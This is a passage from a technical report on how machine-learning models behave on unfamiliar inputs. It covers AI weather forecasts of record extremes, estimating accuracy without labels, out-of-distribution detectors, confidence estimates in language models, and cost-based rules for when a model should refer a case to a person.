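where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, x is the temperature that occurred, 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise, and u is the old record or a point beyond it. Lower is better. Every day counts, so a forecast loses points for false alarms as well as for missed records. The table gives the range of improvement over the physical ensemble across the four AI systems. The last column uses a threshold two standard deviations beyond the old record, measured by how much that month's maximum varies between years.

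| Forecast for heat | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |

The AI ensembles also did better than the physical ensemble on cold records, with few exceptions. Their results for wind were less consistent. Two of the systems lost their advantage at the most extreme thresholds in forecasts ten days ahead, and a small version of the AI model GenCast was worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

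The large figures for extreme heat are uncertain because only 28 cases exceeded the highest threshold, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, since the physical ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. In those 28 cases, the AI system WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physical ensemble on the ordinary version of the score, which covers the whole forecast. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but people in a heatwave care more about the forecast for that day.

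*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also studied 2022, on a finer grid, and found clearer gains from AI on the records that did occur. Between 39% and 45% of observed heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system, WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so on this measure WeatherNext 2 had no advantage over the corrected forecasts that many weather services issue. It still had an advantage on scores that also count false alarms.

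Both teams found that the ranking of AI and physical models can depend on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. That estimate contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but they shared only 317,268. The AI systems had no consistent lead when judged against ERA5, but they led again when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physical ensemble's score for record probabilities by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the older comparison with HRES for 2020, changing the reference reversed the ranking for temperature. The older AI models still had larger errors than HRES in the strength of record winds, regardless of the reference.

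Together, these results are good evidence against a general claim that AI forecasts fail beyond historical records, but weaker evidence that the models extrapolate. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a new local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in the model's training data. A record temperature in London might be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole globe has many examples of such days.

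A direct way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model, which Wessel and colleagues suggest as further work on heat. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues published such a test for tropical cyclones in 2025. They trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out all cyclones of Category 3 or above, and tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. It predicted global weather about as accurately as when trained on the full data, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When the team removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast such storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other basins. FourCastNet is older than the ensembles above and gives a single forecast, so newer systems might do better.

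Other evidence on cyclones is mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. However, an average over 178 storms cannot show how these models would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data. The removal experiment is the most relevant evidence for that case, and it shows that a model can keep its average score while losing the ability to forecast the most dangerous storms.

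### Estimating accuracy with few or no new labels

A hospital that starts using a model on a new scanner may have thousands of new images but hardly any confirmed diagnoses to check the model against, so it would like to estimate the model's accuracy from the images alone.

No method can estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions without either new labels or an assumption about the shift. For example, two hospitals could receive exactly the same images, with the model's diagnoses always correct at one and always wrong at the other. A method that has only the images, the model and the old labelled data must return the same estimate for both hospitals, so it is off by at least 50 percentage points at one of them. Ruling out the second hospital requires assuming that the relation between image and disease has not changed that much. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proved a more general result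 in 2022, that estimating accuracy under an unrestricted shift is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new setting. The methods below differ in what they assume about the shift.

**Importance weighting** reuses the old labelled test set and gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

Here w is the density ratio from the discussion of conformal prediction, and 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ} is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Practitioners often estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If there are equally many of each and this classifier assigns an input probability q of being new, the estimate of w is q / (1 − q).

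The invented classifier from the start of this report is 99% accurate on familiar inputs and 60% accurate on unfamiliar ones. Its test set has 990 familiar inputs and ten unfamiliar ones, but 10% of inputs in the new setting are unfamiliar. To estimate accuracy there, each unfamiliar test input should count ten times and each familiar one about 0.91 times. The weighted estimate is correct on average, at 95.1%. But a tenth of the total weight falls on only ten examples, so the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for accuracy on the original mix.

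Like reweighted conformal prediction, the method works only under covariate shift, and only if the old data include every kind of new input. The estimate leaves out any kinds that are missing from the old data.

**Average thresholded confidence**, which Garg and colleagues proposed in the same paper, uses the model's confidence:

1. On old labelled data, find the threshold t for which the share of answers with confidence below t equals the error rate.
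2. On new unlabelled data, take the share of answers with confidence of at least t as the estimated accuracy.

Three of the ten predictions in the earlier table on selective prediction were wrong, and three had confidence below 0.75, so t could be 0.75. If half of a new batch falls below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 50%. The wrong predictions need not be the ones below the threshold, and one in the table had a confidence of 0.93. But the method assumes that the share of predictions below the threshold will still equal the share of errors in the new setting. Confident errors can violate that assumption. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives only airplanes and labels each one "dog" with 99% confidence, the estimated accuracy is 100%, although every label is wrong.

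**Agreement between models** avoids labels by comparing the answers of several networks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer tends to follow nearly the same line. Agreement can be counted without labels, which gives this procedure:

1. Train several networks and measure how often each pair agrees on old and on new inputs.
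2. Fit Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.
3. Estimate new accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b).

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a network with 95% accuracy on the old test has an estimated accuracy of 87.5% in the new setting. The procedure assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line there. This assumption can fail when networks share a shortcut, because they may keep agreeing with one another after the shortcut stops working.

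*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for estimating a model's performance without labels, finds that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation. To check the cause, *ODP-Bench* splits another image dataset by object category, which creates subgroups without such a correlation. The methods worked much better there, with rank correlations between estimated and actual performance of 0.68 to 0.92 for agreement and 0.74 to 0.88 for average thresholded confidence. Label-free estimates are thus least dependable under the kind of shift that most worries critics of opaque models.

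**Prediction-powered inference**, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs some new labels but makes them go further. Let g(x) be any guess at the probability that the model is right on input x, such as its confidence. For N unlabelled and n labelled inputs from the new setting,

estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σ g(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [cᵢ − g(xᵢ)]

where cᵢ is 1 if the model was right on labelled input i and 0 if it was wrong. The first sum is the average guess over the unlabelled inputs, and the second corrects it by the average amount by which the guesses were too low or too high on the labelled ones. For example, suppose that average confidence is 95% on 10,000 unlabelled scans. On 200 scans with confirmed diagnoses it is 94%, but the model is right on only 83%. The correction is −11 points and the estimate is 84%.

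This method needs no assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one, and it works even if the guesses are poor. Better guesses narrow the margin of error. If the difference between cᵢ and g(xᵢ) has a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.38 for cᵢ alone, the 200 labels give about the same margin of error as 310 would without the guesses. If the guesses are useless, the hospital may do better to ignore them and average the 200 results.

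The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of those in the new setting. Hospitals don't routinely get such a sample, because doctors order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious. Labels from those patients provide little information about cancers that both the doctor and the model missed, so someone has to arrange follow-up for a random selection of patients, including ones who seem healthy. Even without using the model's confidence, about 220 randomly chosen cases are enough to measure an accuracy near 83% to within roughly five points, however conditions have changed.

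## Whether confident errors on unfamiliar inputs can be detected

To identify which scans a model has misread, the system around the model has to check each scan as it arrives, without a label. An accuracy estimate for a whole hospital does not identify individual errors. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors that check individual inputs. Most compute a score from an already trained model and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

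Engineers usually set a detector's threshold on familiar data, often so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and 5% cause false alarms. The detector's miss rate at that threshold, called FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A detector that raised alarms at random would miss 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

### Five ways to score an input

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence and treats a low value as a warning. If z_k is the raw score, or logit, that the network gives to class k, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

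MSP(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The energy score uses the same logits but does not divide by their total:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A high energy score signals that an input may be unfamiliar. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits 10 and 5, and a photograph of an airplane the logits 5 and 0. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gap between the logits, so it is 99.3% for both pictures. The energies are about −10 and −5, so a threshold between them would flag the airplane. This works only if unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits, which ordinary training does not ensure.

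Mahalanobis distance uses the features h(x), the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. For each class c, the engineer computes the average features μ_c of the training examples and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix converts the distance to standard deviations. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of two units in the first feature adds 1 to the score, and the same deviation in the second adds 16.

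An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately on the same task. Its uncertainty has two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. If two networks both give "cat" 50%, the total is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, as one would expect for a blurred photograph. If one network gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 of it is disagreement. High disagreement is supposed to indicate a lack of relevant training examples.

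A detector can use a generative model, which learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs without labels. The detector flags inputs to which the model assigns a low density.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs get further from its training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

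Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. As *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the scaled input eventually remains in a single region, where the logits are

z(tx) = tVx + a

with V and a fixed. The gap between two logits then grows in proportion to t. If the gap is 0.5t in a two-class model, confidence is 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. It approaches 100% unless the leading logits happen to grow at exactly the same rate. The energy score usually fails here too, because growing logits make the input look more familiar. Mahalanobis distance should do better, since the features generally move away from every class average.

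The theorem matters less for images. Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph cannot be scaled up without limit, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot become arbitrarily high. Hein and colleagues also found a way to train image networks to give low confidence far from the training data without losing accuracy on the original task. But a photograph of an unfamiliar animal has ordinary pixel values, and networks can be confident about it for a different reason.

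### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. Users want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but MSP and energy measure how clearly it fits one of the known classes, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual its features are.

One small network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Training did not require the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks. It was as confident on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

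Larger models were better at detecting unfamiliar images, but still did poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks that sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes on three collections of unfamiliar images: textures, plants and animals, and a set of new classes called ImageNet-OOD. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and the other scores based on the network's output also missed over 60%. The largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, missed 45% to 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the score.

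The scores also flag familiar inputs that are merely ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. A good model should be unsure which label to give, even though the photographs come from its training distribution. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

To see whether a better formula would help, the team trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. It still made many mistakes on the harder collections, which suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information. The team then restricted Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions among the features. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but finding those directions required the unfamiliar images. The directions that helped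 one network with ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures, plants and animals.

The results for language look worse. The model tested judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was 96.3% accurate on familiar text. The output-based scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than flagging pairs at random. They also failed to flag 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. However, the caption pairs involve the same task as the training data, and the model may have answered many of them correctly.

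### Attempts to repair the scores

In outlier exposure, developers add unfamiliar examples to the training data and reward the network for dividing its confidence evenly over all classes when it receives one:

loss = average error on familiar inputs + α × average distance from an even split on outliers

Both averages use cross-entropy, a standard penalty for misplaced probability, and α sets the weight of the second. When Li and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies small photographs, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but not handwritten digits, which looked little like the outliers used in training. Its accuracy on altered pictures of the classes it knew also fell by more than 10%, because the training had lowered its confidence on pictures it might otherwise have classified correctly.

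Developers can add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Li and colleagues' argument against ensembles is more theoretical. They argue that networks disagree because training data is limited, so with unlimited familiar data the disagreement should disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes would still exist. In their test with three classes, detection did get worse as familiar data grew. But the test varied only the last layer of the network and kept the features fixed. Separately trained networks can learn different features, and familiar data need not make them agree on unfamiliar inputs. The 50 ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues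 trained had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but still differed on pixelated ones. Li and colleagues are right that disagreement is not the same as unfamiliarity, but their experiment is weak evidence of how well ordinary ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs.

Larger models and more varied training data generally improved detection across 54 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, however, detection improved most in networks previously trained on the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" images were drawn, partly because these networks had already seen the images.

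Generative models seem better suited to the problem, but a low density is not the same as a high probability of coming from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, and up to a constant,

p(unfamiliar | x) ∝ p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

A model of the training inputs provides only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely an input is among familiar data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a normal curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from the same curve centred on 2. A generative model that fits the familiar data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags the largest values first and reaches 0.92. A good generative model can also be a poor detector on real images. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures, which it could often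 reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that many papers set out to catch a classifier's errors but then test whether a detector recognises outliers. They imagine a classifier for apes and bears that receives a breed of ape missing from its training data. If it answers "ape", most users would want to keep the answer, but a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs may reward a detector for rejecting it.

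Jaeger and colleagues therefore scored detectors by the errors that get through. They averaged the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers, over all possible thresholds, so a lower score is better. The table gives this score for one of their classifiers, a large network fine-tuned on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The mix of test images changes from row to row, so the useful comparison is within a row.

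| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across six groups of datasets, none of the published methods tested beat plain softmax confidence over the full range of failures. Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else. Detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs were strongest on classes that differed greatly from the training data. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence on medical images.

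Some of the apparent weakness of softmax confidence comes from rounding. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, so many of a very confident network's values are rounded to exactly 1. Confident errors with that value can then no longer be ranked below confident correct answers. For a network with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95 just by using 64 bits.

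*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, tested seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A hospital that wants to catch misread scans should therefore start with the model's own confidence scores, and add a detector for unfamiliar inputs if it expects kinds of scan for which none of the model's possible answers is correct.

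### What detectors can still do

Li and colleagues suggest that developers should often make models cope with a shift instead of flagging it. The best reply is that some inputs lack the information needed for the task. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a covariate shift can make the original task ill-posed even when the set of labels stays the same. For example, if an X-ray is so overexposed that the lungs are invisible, the patient still either has pneumonia or does not, but the image cannot show which, so the system should reject it.

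*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows mathematically that several detection methods trained with outliers estimate the probability that an input is familiar, either alone or combined with information from the classification task. This is a possible answer to the criticism that detectors estimate the wrong quantity, because that probability is the best possible score if the outliers in training resemble those in use. An airport that knows which objects turn up on its scanner belts may be able to collect suitable examples, but the makers of a self-driving car cannot collect every object that might lie in the road.

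Ordinary benchmarks can overstate how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that researchers often tune a detector on some images from an unfamiliar dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. A detector that has learned to recognise that dataset will pass, even if it cannot recognise other unfamiliar images. In the study, more elaborate detectors did better on this usual test, but not on a dataset left out of the tuning.

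Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The benchmark counted memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, AUROC rose to 0.911. Still, in 19 settings without this flaw, a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector limited to familiar data matched it. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, but this shortfall agrees with what Li and colleagues found.

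How well a detector works depends mostly on how different the new inputs are. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied models trained on a single kind of image. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance missed 25.6% of images from other domains, and a new training method lowered this to 13.9%. A detector built directly on a large general-purpose network missed only 1% of such images but 81% of new classes from the same domain. The paper calls detecting these new classes "largely unsolved".

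Results also vary with the task and with how developers trained the model. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to labelled outliers had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 image models and found that many detectors that worked after standard training did worse when the training recipe changed. A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another model. Using a detector to catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest model is reasonable, but relying on it to flag an unfamiliar lung disease that looks like one the model was trained on is much less so.

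### How many alarms are true

Even a detector with a respectable score can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, TPR the share of those that the detector catches, and FPR the share of familiar inputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose a detector catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones, slightly better than the average output-based score in the ImageNet tests. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would produce these alarms:

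| Share unfamiliar | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 400 | 4,950 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 4,500 | 47% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 89% |

When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, more than nine in ten alarms are false. If the detector still catches the same share of unfamiliar inputs, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4% for half the alarms to be correct. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions.

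A flagged input is still seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as an average one. The invented classifier from the start of the report is 99% accurate on familiar inputs and 60% accurate on the unfamiliar 1%. If the alarms are unrelated to its errors within each group, the 5,350 flagged inputs contain about 160 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 50 on familiar ones. A doctor would have to review all 5,350 to catch these 210 or so errors, and would still miss about 1,180 others. The classifier would be 98.75% accurate on the unflagged inputs, only slightly better than its 98.6% on all inputs.

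For this reason alone, a detector can look far better in validation than in use, like the spam filter in the first section. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a different kind of detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two collections where most or all cases were positive. On a collection where only 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, and the formula above predicted 17.7%.

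The false-alarm rate may change with the mix of classes. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 2% of cat pictures and 8% of dog pictures as unfamiliar. If the two are equally common, the overall rate is 5%, but if dogs become 90% of the input, it rises to 7.4%. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) identifies this drift as a weakness of using one threshold for all classes. A label shift can therefore look like an increase in unfamiliar inputs even when there are none.

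### Confidence in language models

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model, because few people outside its developer know what text it was trained on. A language model also answers in sentences instead of labels, so the probability it gives each token (a word or piece of a word) depends partly on wording. For example, it may split the probability for the first word between "Paris" and "The", as in "The capital", even when almost all the answers it is likely to give name Paris.

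The easiest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) calls it well established that language models tend to be overconfident. Better prompts do not consistently correct this, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), although combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

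Stated confidence is not an independent check on the token probabilities either. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two for one mid-sized model and found a positive correlation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. If the token probabilities are misleadingly high, the model's stated confidence may be too.

Stated probabilities can also be incoherent. A claim can't be less likely than a stronger claim that implies it, so a model should be at least as sure that a mountain is over 3,000 metres high as that it is over 4,000. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested whether confidence estimates met logical requirements and found that models gave the weaker claim lower confidence 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

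Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning:

1. Sample several answers, with the randomness of the model's output switched on.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. *HalluScan* (2026) puts two answers in one group if a second model judges that each implies the other.
3. Let q_c be the share of answers in group c, and compute H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c.

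Suppose someone asks a model five times when a bridge opened. Three answers give 1932 in different words, one gives 1930 and one gives 1934. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, is 1.37 bits. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 2.32 if all five differed. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy in 2024 to detect confabulations, one kind of false answer, and that it also worked on new questions.

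There is some evidence that agreement remains more reliable than stated confidence when the questions change. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) set thresholds on one collection of questions and used them on another. Stated confidence did badly on trivia even when the threshold was set on the same collection. Overall, thresholds set on mathematics problems worked worst for trivia, but semantic entropy was one of only three methods whose error stayed low whichever collection supplied the threshold. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on agreement had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

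These tests change the collection, the subject or the language, but the models may have trained on similar material in every case. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) came closer to unfamiliar questions by asking for numerical estimates that a model could not recall. Each model had to combine what it knew and give a range of plausible values with probabilities. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy in all the models tested. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that good calibration on trivia may not carry over to questions without a memorised answer.

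Agreement between repeated answers cannot reveal a consistent error, because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times has a semantic entropy of zero, just like a model that is right five times. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such confident errors even on questions whose answers the models knew, so they are not confined to unfamiliar subjects. *HACK* (2025) found more of them when it sampled answers with less randomness. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and reports better detection where semantic entropy fails. Other researchers train probes on the model's internal activations. Without access to the model's internals, a user who suspects a consistent error has to check the answer against another source.

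The base-rate problem also affects automated checking. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluated language models that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. Even the best tool tested would raise four or five false alarms for each invented reference it caught, so an editor would have to look up every flagged reference before accusing anyone.

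## What a confident error should cost

A detector that raises mostly false alarms can still be worth having if the few errors it catches would have caused serious harm. Judging this requires comparing the harm from a wrong answer with the burden of a referral, in which the model declines and a person or another system handles the case. The comparison also matters to people who design tests for language models, who decide how many points a wrong answer loses, and to insurers, who decide what to charge for covering wrong answers.

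### When a model should decline

Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, a referral costs R and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)E on average. The model should answer only when this is less than the cost of a referral:

(1 − p)E < R, which means p > 1 − R/E

Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, a model should answer only when the expected cost of a wrong answer is lower than the cost of a referral. If a wrong answer costs €1,000 and a referral €50, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. The cost of a referral can vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate cost for each input. At night, for example, a referral may mean waking a radiologist, so the confidence threshold for answering should be lower than during the day.

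Different errors can also have different costs. Let q be the probability that a patient is ill, and suppose that a missed illness costs €1,000, a false alarm €100 and a referral €10. Answering "healthy" costs €1,000q on average, so it is cheaper than a referral only if q is below 1%. Answering "ill" costs €100(1 − q) on average, so it is cheaper than a referral only if q is above 90%. The model should refer patients when q is between 1% and 90%.

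Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. But the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold an input falls on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

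Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs violate even this weaker requirement. The hypothetical classifier from the start of this report gives 99% confidence on every input, but is right on only 60% of the unfamiliar ones. With a threshold of 95%, it answers all of them, at an average cost of €400 each, when a referral would have cost €50.

### Costs that an average hides

So far every error by this classifier has cost the same. Suppose instead that an error on an unfamiliar input costs fifty times as much as an ordinary one:

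| Inputs | Errors | Cost per error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 familiar | 990 | 1 | 990 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar | 400 | 50 | 20,000 |

The unfamiliar 1% of inputs now accounts for about 95% of the expected cost. Accuracy is still 98.6%, because every error lowers it by the same amount. If unfamiliar inputs grew to 10% of the total, accuracy would fall only to 95.1%, but the expected cost would rise almost tenfold, from 20,990 to 200,900.

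The factor of fifty is invented. Unfamiliar inputs are sometimes, though not always, the ones where errors do the most harm. The strongest cyclones, for instance, do the most damage and provide the fewest training examples.

Unequal error costs also strengthen the case for the detector in the previous section, which flagged 5,350 inputs to catch about 210 errors, about 160 of them on unfamiliar inputs. Each error on an unfamiliar input now counts as 50 ordinary errors. If reviewers correct every error they see, the detector saves the equivalent of about 160 × 50 + 50 × 1 = 8,050 ordinary errors, or 1.5 per flagged input. It is worth using if a review costs less than 1.5 ordinary errors, compared with 0.04 when all errors cost the same.

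Average cost is a better guide than accuracy, but it can also hide rare disasters. The classifier's average cost is 0.21 per input. A second model that made 20,990 ordinary errors and no high-cost ones would have exactly the same average. Many people would prefer the second model because a hospital or company can plan for steady, small losses.

Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure financial risk, distinguishes the two models. It is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. For the classifier, the worst 1,000 of the 100,000 outcomes are 400 errors that cost 50 each and 600 that cost 1 each, so the expected shortfall is (400 × 50 + 600) / 1,000 = 20.6. For the second model it is 1. The 99th percentile of cost does not distinguish them, because it is 1 for both.

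The drawback is that the result depends on only a few cases. A test set of 1,000 inputs would contain about four of the heavily penalized errors, and an unlucky sample might contain one or none. A tail measure specifies what to estimate, but the tester still needs more data to estimate it well.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate near the threshold, so developers need a scoring method that rewards accurate confidence. Let q be the confidence a model reports in an answer, and p the true probability that the answer is right. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on q and whether the answer is right. The rule is *proper* if reporting q = p always gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher one.

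The Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and outcome: (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The plain gap, without squaring, isn't strictly proper, and a developer who used it would reward exaggeration. If p is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected gap of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.40.

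The logarithmic score, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. But it treats confident errors very differently:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 9.21 |

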